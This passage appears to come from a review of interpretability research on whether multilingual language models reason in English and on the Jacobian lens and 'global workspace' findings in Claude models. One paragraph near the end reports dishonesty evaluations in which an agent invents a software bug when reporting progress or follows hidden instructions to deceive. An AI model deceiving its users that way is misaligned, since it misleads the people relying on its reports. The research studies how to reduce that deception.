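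The antonym swaps in Haiku don't show whether the shared concepts are English, because the inserted concept features came from English prompts. Those features would work in a Chinese sentence whether the concepts were language-neutral or the model worked in English.

### An English word between French and Chinese

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate. The researchers studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. They applied the logit lens at every layer. To compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation, they used 139 Chinese words for which both were single tokens.

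In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then declined as the probability of the Chinese word increased, slowly at first and then sharply in the last five layers. The pattern held for all three sizes of Llama 2, and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

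Wendler and colleagues also examined the positions of the vectors and concluded that the middle layers use a "concept space" partly separate from the directions that pick out particular tokens. They think English words show up because this space is biased towards English, not because the model first produces an English answer and then translates it.

The logit lens can make even a language-neutral concept look English because its only outputs are tokens. It scores each token by multiplying the model's vector by that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose a vector represents a flower and contains no information about language. The score might still be 9 for "flower" and 6 for the Chinese word because the English row lies closer to the vector. Softmax turns this difference of 3 into a ratio of e³, or about 20 to 1, so "flower" would get about 95% of the two words' combined probability.

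The tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to each layer's state before reading it, has the opposite problem. The correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, so when the final word is Chinese, it can learn to turn an English-looking state into a Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" any intermediate step through English.

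### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the best case for English as the working language because they combine the lens with interventions. They had four open models write freely instead of predicting a single word, and collected 720 sentences from each. They then checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the lens's readings before the model wrote that word.

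When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" had no English stage. Across the models, it was mostly nouns and verbs that passed through English. For Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model with the widest range of training languages.

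In one Dutch example, the lens showed the English word "growing" several tokens before Llama wrote "kweken" (to grow), and the researchers suggest that the model may plan words in English. But the prompt already contained "telen", another Dutch word for growing crops, so the lens may have been picking up that word rather than a plan.

The results of the steering experiment are harder to explain by the limits of the lens. Schut and colleagues made steering vectors from the difference between activations on sentences about a topic and activations on contrasting sentences, much as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. They tested 72 target words with vectors from each of five languages, and used a second vector to encourage the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and stayed coherent. English topic vectors generally worked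 best, even better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concepts were universal, vectors from every language should have worked about equally well.

That argument assumes the vectors were equally good estimates of the concept. A model that processes English better than Dutch may produce a better estimate from English sentences, even if the concept is the same in both languages. The vectors for one word in different languages were fairly similar, though each had a part specific to its language. Removing the English part from the English vectors would help to separate the explanations. If they kept their advantage, they were probably just better estimates, but if they lost it, the English part itself was useful.

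The team also blended the vectors for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and English:

α·h_Dutch + (1 − α)·h_English

As α changed, accuracy stayed about as expected for the two languages, so the models could usually keep the fact while changing the language of the answer. They tended to answer in English, which the researchers take as further evidence of an English-centred space. This tendency is equally consistent with language-neutral concepts and English as the default output language.

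Schut and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain why their conclusion differs from Wendler's. A translation prompt has one right next word, while free writing allows many. They also point out that a model may represent a concept in one form but use another when it writes.

### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses multilingual features in its middle layers but favours English when it turns them into words. In the antonym graphs, the multilingual features had stronger direct weights to English output tokens than to French or Chinese ones. Words in other languages relied more on intermediate features, such as those for saying "large" in a particular language.

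The graphs also contain a double inhibition, where one feature suppresses another that would have suppressed the answer. An English quotation mark activates features that suppress a group of other features. That group lowers the score of "large" and raises the scores of its equivalents in other languages, so suppressing the group raises the score of "large". For example, the strongest negative edge from one English-quote feature leads to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses them in other languages, especially English.

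Direct weights like these could produce the pattern Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama 2. If the logit lens were applied to a middle layer of Haiku, it would include the direct weights that favour English but leave out the later features that turn a concept into a French word. The lens could then show "large" on a French prompt even if every active concept feature were multilingual.

This account explains a lot, but it comes from a few prompts in one model, and the graph's edges describe the transcoder rather than the model itself. One way to test it is to suppress the features for saying "large" in French without activating any for another language. If English is the default, Haiku should then answer in English.

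### Different probes on the same hidden states

If a model has an internal language, different ways of measuring it should give the same answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, September 2026) tested this on up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, a highly multilingual open model, and most had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

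The researchers compared three probes. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens. For open-ended text, the researchers generated short continuations from a middle-layer state and had a separate classifier identify their language. The third probe, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), doesn't use words at all. For each language and layer, it fits a cloud, with a centre and a spread, to the model's vectors on up to 100 texts. It then estimates the language ℓ of a new vector h as

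P(ℓ | h) = N_ℓ(h) / (the sum of N_k(h) over all candidate languages k)

Here N_ℓ(h) is the density of language ℓ's cloud at h. The GMM therefore measures which language's usual activations a state resembles, while the lenses measure which language's words that state would produce.

On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the GMM did. The gap was especially large in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 8B, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. In those layers, the logit lens still strongly favoured English, while the GMM already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured the question's language, as expected from its training.

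Bayazit and colleagues also measured how often the GMM and the logit lens gave the same language the highest probability. They used sentences in 21 languages at ten stages in the training of Apertus-8B and OLMo-2 7B, a more English-centred model. Agreement stayed low throughout training in both models and was especially low in Apertus. This is consistent with the exam-question results, where both probes gave English little probability in the finished Apertus, because the probes can both give English a low probability and still favour different languages. When the GMM assigned a state in Apertus to a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English.

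The disagreement doesn't show that the GMM is right. The GMM also has to divide its probability among languages, so it assigns a neutral vector to the nearest cloud or spreads it over several. Similarities in script may also affect the result. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth to settle the matter, and they ran no interventions. Still, the disagreement weakens any claim that a model "thinks in English" if the only evidence is the logit lens.

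The lens still seems to measure something about the models, because it detects less English in those with more multilingual training. In translations between two non-English languages, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2 7B, a weaker one in Aya 23 8B, and weaker still in Apertus. However, these models also differ in other ways.

### Changing the training data

The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English learned from equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers. A model therefore doesn't need English, or any dominant language, to develop shared concepts. (The researchers call this shared space a "pivot language", but they don't mean that the model translates everything into one of the four.)

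Models that see a lot of English may still favor it. When the team raised the English share of the training data from 20% to 90%, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. The overlap among the other languages was initially higher, at 89%. More English in the training data therefore seems to make the other languages' features more like English ones, but only modestly in these small models. The dominant language also had fewer features that were active on a large share of its tokens. The researchers interpret this as a sign that English is the default output, as in Haiku.

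In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to compare three larger models: Aya 23 8B, trained on a balanced mix of languages, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on Chinese. When the models translated from English to Chinese, English dominated Llama 3.1 until the final layers. In Aya, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, though English was still the strongest. In the Chinese version of Llama 2, Chinese dominated most layers.

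The Chinese result suggests that any bias is towards a model's strongest language, not English in particular. But that model's developers had also added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary, which probably gave the lens more whole Chinese words to return. English-to-Chinese translation is also a poor test for a pivot language, because the English word is already in the prompt and the Chinese word is the answer. Across 54 translation tasks, using a language as the output significantly changed the lens's readings for 12 of 13 languages, while using it as the input did so for 7. Much of what the lens detects may therefore be preparation for the next word.

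Another approach tests whether training on a second language changes a model's English concepts. In *Double Trouble* (August 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same design and tokenizer. Some were trained only on English, and the others were also trained on one of eight languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. The researchers then compared the positions of English concepts relative to one another across the models.

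Two separately trained models use unrelated internal coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other concepts on 50 contrasts. For example, they measured where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. If x is a concept's vector and u is the direction of a contrast, then the disagreement between models A and B is

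D = the average of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B| over the 1,000 concepts

From this, the team subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point. A result of zero would mean that adding a second language made no more difference than retraining the English-only model.

All 32 comparisons gave positive results, though some were quite uncertain. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers. In the 16 comparisons where both models used the same English documents, the mean difference was 0.386 for the networks' internal states but only 0.014 for the input vectors of the words. Two models could therefore have closely aligned input vectors for English words and still arrange English concepts differently.

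Mukherjee and colleagues controlled separately for the amount of English and the total amount of training. When the bilingual and English-only models saw the same amount of English, the median difference was 0.16 with shared documents and 0.18 with separate ones, but the bilingual model trained for twice as long. When both trained for the same total number of steps, the median differences were 0.53 and 0.32, but the bilingual model saw half as much English. Comparing a 1,500-step English-only model with a 3,000-step one would show how much change to expect without a second language.

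All eight bilingual conditions had the same amount of training and the same amount of English, but the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language. This suggests that the particular language matters, though each bilingual condition had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the individual shifts.

The results fit better with the view that every training language helps shape the shared concepts than with the view that other languages are translated into a fixed set of English ones. If the concepts were fixed, learning a second language should not have moved them. However, half of the bilingual models' training was in the second language, so a model trained on 90% English might change much less. The researchers also measured only the concepts' positions inside the models, not whether the models wrote anything differently.

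### How languages enter and leave the shared space

A model that uses a shared space needs some way to move each language into it and back out. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (September 2025), Tezuka and Inoue looked for individual MLP neurons that do this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

For each neuron i, they calculated how much its contribution moves a sentence's vector towards the centre C of a target space:

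score_i = the average over sentences of [cos(h + a_i·v_i, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the residual stream just before the MLP, a_i is the neuron's activation, v_i is the vector it writes, and cos is cosine similarity. The researchers looked in layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move a language's representations towards the shared space, and in layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them back towards the language's own space for output.

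In Llama 3 8B, an English sentence and its translation normally have much more similar vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the 1,000 highest-scoring entry neurons for a language, about 0.2% of all neurons, sharply reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Japanese and Korean converged least. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, both stayed partly separate from the other languages even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. The exit neurons were also more specific to one language than the entry neurons. This is compatible with Haiku's graphs, where features for saying a word in a particular language come late.

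The effect on answering questions is harder to reconcile with this account. Tezuka and Inoue chose questions that Llama 3 already answered reasonably well and measured how much of the correct wording its answers contained. Scores started at about 0.65 out of 1 in all four languages.

| Language | Drop with entry neurons off | Drop with random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.41 | 0.03 |
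| Japanese | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Switching off the neurons caused the biggest losses in Dutch and Italian, the two languages that start out closest to English. If the neurons mainly carried distant languages into the shared space, Japanese and Korean should probably have lost the most. Perhaps the neurons for Dutch and Italian also have more general functions, in which case switching them off should make answers in English worse too. Or the model may rely less on the shared space for Japanese and Korean.

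Tezuka and Inoue's study can't show that the shared space is English, because they calculated the centre of that space by averaging each English sentence with its translation. This built English into the target that the neurons appeared to move towards.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Much of the evidence fits more than one of the three accounts. All three are consistent with English words appearing under the logit lens, and with this becoming less common as training becomes more multilingual. But they predict different results when a researcher removes the English part of the computation.

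| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| English is the working language | Removing the English word from the middle layers should spoil a French-to-Chinese translation | No direct test, but averaged concepts that exclude English still work |
| Concepts lie closest to English | Removing the lean towards English should leave the meaning intact | No direct test, though more English in training increases feature overlap |
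| English is the default output | Removing the features for French output should produce an English answer | Haiku's graphs agree, but a direct test is missing |

The strict version of the working-language account looks the weakest. Körner and colleagues averaged concepts over languages other than English and inserted them into EuroLLM, which could still turn them into the right words. This result and the shared features in the model trained without English make it unlikely that shared concepts have to be English words. Neither result tested whether models trained heavily on English choose English nouns and verbs internally when they write freely, as Schut and colleagues argue, so that remains possible.

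The other two accounts, that concepts lie closest to English and that features have stronger direct weights to English words, can describe the same fact. Apart from normalisation, a feature's direct weight to a word is its output vector multiplied by the word's row of the unembedding matrix. The logit lens uses the same multiplication to measure how close a state is to a word. The accounts differ only if the lean towards English affects meaning as well as the choice of output word, for example if the concept behind a French word takes on associations that only the word's English translation has.

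Ambiguous English words can help test whether the shared concepts are English. French has "banque" for the institution and "rive" for the side of a river, and Chinese also has separate words, but English can use "bank" for both. If a model translates from French to Chinese through the English word, it should confuse these two senses more often than similar pairs of meanings that have different English names. If English is only the default output, the ambiguity should cause no extra confusion. A model could avoid the confusion by keeping two separate internal versions of "bank", but then it would be working with the two meanings, not the English word.

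## Reading unspoken concepts with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, which makes it an unreliable guide to what language a concept is in. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) avoided that assumption in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens (J-lens) estimates how activity in a middle layer usually affects the words a model produces, now or later. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked the most important results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The J-lens can test claims about silent reasoning and planning without transcoders, which are trained copies of the model's MLPs.

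### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers. It changes the final layer's vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian matrix between the two vectors records these effects, and the J-lens averages many such matrices:

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

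Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's training data. To read an activation h_ℓ, they calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say it. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

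Averaging the Jacobian across contexts separates the words a representation generally promotes from those it promotes on one prompt. Suppose a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Strengthening its representation of a spider would make "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the representation to "8". In other contexts the representation would promote other words, but it should promote "spider" fairly consistently, so "spider" stands out in the average.

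The matrices only need to be computed once per model, which takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The J-lens did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt requires a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in every set. It did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and substantially better on poetry and multilingual prompts. On one two-step prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below them. The tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start and never ranked "Mars"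 first, because it is trained to match the final prediction.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find intermediate steps rather than the output. The model's output also depends more on the J-lens's directions. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

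### Why the J-space is not an ordinary subspace

At each layer ℓ, a token's J-lens vector is its row of W_U · J_ℓ. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and these vectors typically span the whole stream. If the J-space were defined as everything that can be built by adding and subtracting them, nearly any activation would belong to it.

The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at once, and only in positive amounts. An activation is in the J-space if

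h = c_1·v_1 + c_2·v_2 + … + c_k·v_k, with every c_i at or above zero

for some choice of k J-lens vectors. They usually set k to 25 or less.

An example in a flat plane shows why the J-space isn't a subspace. Suppose three arrows start from one point, spaced 120 degrees apart. Adding and subtracting any amounts of two of them can reach every point in the plane. If only one arrow can be used at a time (k = 1), and only in positive amounts, the reachable points form three rays. A subspace has to contain the sum of any two of its members, but adding points from two different rays gives a point that isn't on any of the three. In a real model, the J-space is a very large collection of such pieces, one for each choice of k tokens.

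The J-space captures only part of most activations. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the rest is its remainder. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time. Together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random vectors would explain, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space.

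### Noise, concepts, then the next word

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. Below about layer 38, J-lens readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they show abstract words that often persist across neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

One experiment shows the last two stages. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" on the wall. At the token "ook", the lens showed words such as "fruit" and "thinking" in the middle layers, and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at the same token, though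 the copied text contained no numbers.

The early noise could mean that these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails so far from the output. To look for a boundary without the J-lens, the team replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model itself therefore seems to change around that layer, though the earlier layers may still hold content that the lens can't read.

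A concept's role can also depend on the layer. The researchers wrote sentences that implied France, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Suppressing the "France" vector in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Suppressing it in layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect when the model was asked to name the country, but when asked for a different one, it said "France" about five times as often. Across 63 such prompts, the earlier representation seems to have helped the model keep a word out of its answer.

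### Changing a silent step

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the team exchanged two concepts. If an activation contains amounts c_s and c_t of the J-lens vectors v_s and v_t, the changed activation is

h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)·v_s + (c_s − c_t)·v_t

This swaps the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" on the question about legs changed the answer from "8" to "6".

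The researchers repeated this swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing the new concept at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept on 54% of the questions in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much broader evidence than the Dallas experiment, and it comes from a different method. But every question had a known intermediate step with a one-token name, so these percentages don't measure how often the models reason this way on ordinary text.

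Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model still had to get from the animal to the number. If the "ant" vector had already contained some of "6", the researchers would have inserted the answer along with the animal, and both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out the intermediate values, 21 and 42. The lens's top-ranked value was 21 at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The team then changed each intermediate value using differences between average activations, without the J-lens. Changing 21 altered the answer when done at around layer 71, and changing 42 did so at around layer 79. The lens therefore showed the values in the order the model used them.

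The researchers also built an attribution graph for this problem in Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens vectors instead of transcoder features. Each vector belongs to a token, so each node had a label. Replacing the node for "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Inserting 63 had different effects depending on which step it replaced. It made 133 much more likely when it replaced 21, and 70 more likely when it replaced 42.

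The graph was far less complete than one built from transcoders. Most of the influence on the answer passed through remainders that the lens couldn't decode. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering.

### One concept for several questions

If the model stores "France" once for many uses, a single change should affect its answers to different questions. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes four prompts about the country. Making the same replacement of "France" with "China" inside the model each time changed its answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency.

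Gurnee and colleagues got more mixed results across their full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, but number-word swaps never did.

Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The result for countries shows that one representation can be used to answer several questions, but it doesn't show that this is true for every concept.

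### A planned rhyme and a Chinese antonym

The team gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and read the J-lens at the start of the next line. The lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the model's line ended in "morning light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is evidence of backward planning, since a word the model hadn't yet written affected the word before it. But it is only one word of preparation, like the "golden light" that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma-2 9B. Anthropic says the whole line changes, which is more than the published example shows. The researchers also made the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose "coming", so they didn't show that the plan came from the start of the line. Lindsey and colleagues did show this for Claude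 3.5 Haiku, by steering it at the newline alone.

When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the readings from the middle layers included the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the vectors for those English words with the ones for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense and keeps track of which language to answer in.

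The swap doesn't show that the model chose an English word and translated it. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens could give a shared concept an English label, which would happen if the concept most often led to English output in the texts used for the average. Averaging the Jacobians over Chinese text alone would help test this. If the label changed to a Chinese word and the swap still worked, the English label would reflect the lens more than the concept.

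Some of the model's transcoder features fit the idea of shared concepts better. The J-lens can read what activates a feature separately from what the feature writes. One feature responds to "water" in several languages together with common French words, and it writes the beginning of "eau". Others do the same for the French words for "love" and "game". Here the model seems to combine a multilingual concept with information about the output language.

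### What the model can do with the J-space suppressed

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks.

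The researchers conclude that continuing a text is automatic and doesn't depend on the J-space. But they altered the J-space only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still attend to the unaltered J-space of the original Spanish text when continuing the passage.

A test of line lengths avoids this problem. Models track how many characters a line contains so that they can break the next one at the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model can evidently use a count without representing it in the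 J-space, and represent it there when a question requires it.

For a broader test, the team suppressed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of layers. They spared any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting its answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The following tasks were almost unaffected:

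- multiple-choice questions
- finding the odd one out
- extracting answers from a passage
- judging sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's scores to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. In ordinary text, the suppressed model stayed fluent but tended to lose what it had inferred from context. For instance, it might no longer use a botanist's nationality when completing a species name.

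Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need it. But the experiment removed only ten of the roughly 25 active vectors, and trivia questions were among the tasks that suffered. Whether a task suffered may depend as much on whether the model had to produce its own answer as on whether it had to reason, since most of the unaffected tasks let it choose an option or copy an answer. The experiment spared only likely next tokens, so it may also have removed words the model was about to use a little later, such as the rhymes in a sonnet. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

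### Concepts that the model could put into words

The concepts in these experiments affect the model before it outputs the words for them, and often it never outputs those words. The J-lens still identifies each concept by a word the model could output, partly because the lens has exactly one vector for each token and can return only tokens. It shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two unconnected words. It also can't show how concepts relate to one another, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the eight legs belong to the spider.

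To get around the one-token limit, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of those passages and corrected for how activations normally vary. On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens got much worse as the name of the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. Swapping the template lens's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from Russian to German. So the model can reason with a concept that has no one-token name, and the J-lens fails to show it because of a limitation in the lens.

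The template lens still finds concepts through words that the model is about to say. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes skips to the answer. Neither lens could show a concept that can't be put into words.

Other results do suggest that representations tied to words have a special role in the model. In one experiment, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". The team then built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging and comparing ordinary activations, and split each one into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component contained only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder.

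The difference was smaller for reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15% of a probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also held the original concept's J-space values fixed.

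Holding those values fixed keeps the original concept active, so the fall to 6% shows that the J-space component outweighs the remainder when the two conflict. It is weaker evidence that the remainder would have no effect by itself. Still, the lens's design can't explain why such a small part of an independently made probe had so much influence.

If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, training it to say different things should also change its behavior when it doesn't say them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They trained it only on the reflections, then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such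 as "honestly" had become more active in the J-space, and suppressing 176 related vectors raised the score to 0.22. Suppressing them in the original model made no difference.

On a second test, about professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it back to 0.23. Here suppression also made the original model worse, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase may have been unrelated to the training.

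The researchers see two ways to explain the connection with words. Because a language model acts only by producing tokens, it may be convenient for it to store intermediate results in a form close to its output. Or the J-space may be only the part of a larger system that a lens built around words can find. Their measurements of sparse autoencoder features lend some support to the second explanation. In some middle layers, the MLPs amplified the features that best matched the J-space more strongly than they amplified the J-lens vectors, so the vectors may only approximate the directions the model uses.

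The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model uses concepts before it outputs words. It doesn't show that the model thinks independently of language, because the experiments demonstrating this use mostly involve concepts the model can readily name. The unlabelled representations might include other kinds of thought, or they might mostly carry routine information such as grammar and formatting. Autoencoder features far from the J-space largely carried such routine information, but these autoencoders may mix several representations in one feature.

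### The comparison with a global workspace

The researchers took their tests from global workspace theory, an account of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to the theory, specialised processes work mostly in parallel and without awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many of them can read it. The J-space is similarly small, and the model can report its contents and use them for different tasks.

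The model's weights also provide evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The team identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied J-space content between positions. Switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers injected a concept with these heads off and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept at a rate of 0.09 instead of 0.54.

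In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They accept that the J-space makes information available for report and flexible reasoning. In their theory, being conscious of something means having it available in this way. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and the experiments on access don't depend on the answer.

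One of Dehaene and Naccache's reservations concerns "ignition", the tendency in people for information near the threshold of awareness to enter the workspace either fully or not at all. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Later analyses of mixed country names do show the model settling abruptly on one interpretation. They consider this suggestive but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

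Another concern was that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items people usually hold in working memory. Later tests with word lists suggest that the model holds fewer separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read unrelated words, only about six remained in the lens across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens once the model had read only the first few. Those words probably all reflected one concept, the category.

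The model also had some trouble doing two silent tasks at once. When it had to solve 3² − 2 while thinking about a concept, the answer reached the top of the lens readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only silent task. The arithmetic and the concept almost never appeared at the same token, while two concepts without arithmetic shared tokens about as often as expected by chance. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

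They see the model's lack of sustained activity as a more basic difference. Loops between brain regions keep information active in a person's workspace, whereas a transformer makes only one pass through its layers for each token. It can take several steps within that pass and read back what it has written, but it can't keep revising an unspoken thought in the same way. The J-space also shares its neurons with everything else the model represents.

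Anthropic invited this commentary, and the pair discussed the work with one of its researchers over several rounds while the paper was still changing. Their criticism improved the experiments, but it wasn't an independent test of the results. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model in a separate contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

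Others can now try the same, since Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, and Neuronpedia offers J-lens readings for open models. Model size is an obvious thing to test, because nearly all the original experiments used large production models. The researchers don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none.

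## Comparing written reasoning with the computation inside

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, the circuit trace is the only account of how it did so. If the model does write out its reasoning, researchers can compare that reasoning with the trace. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the two sometimes agree, but they disagree when the model explains how it adds two numbers.

### Two routes to 95

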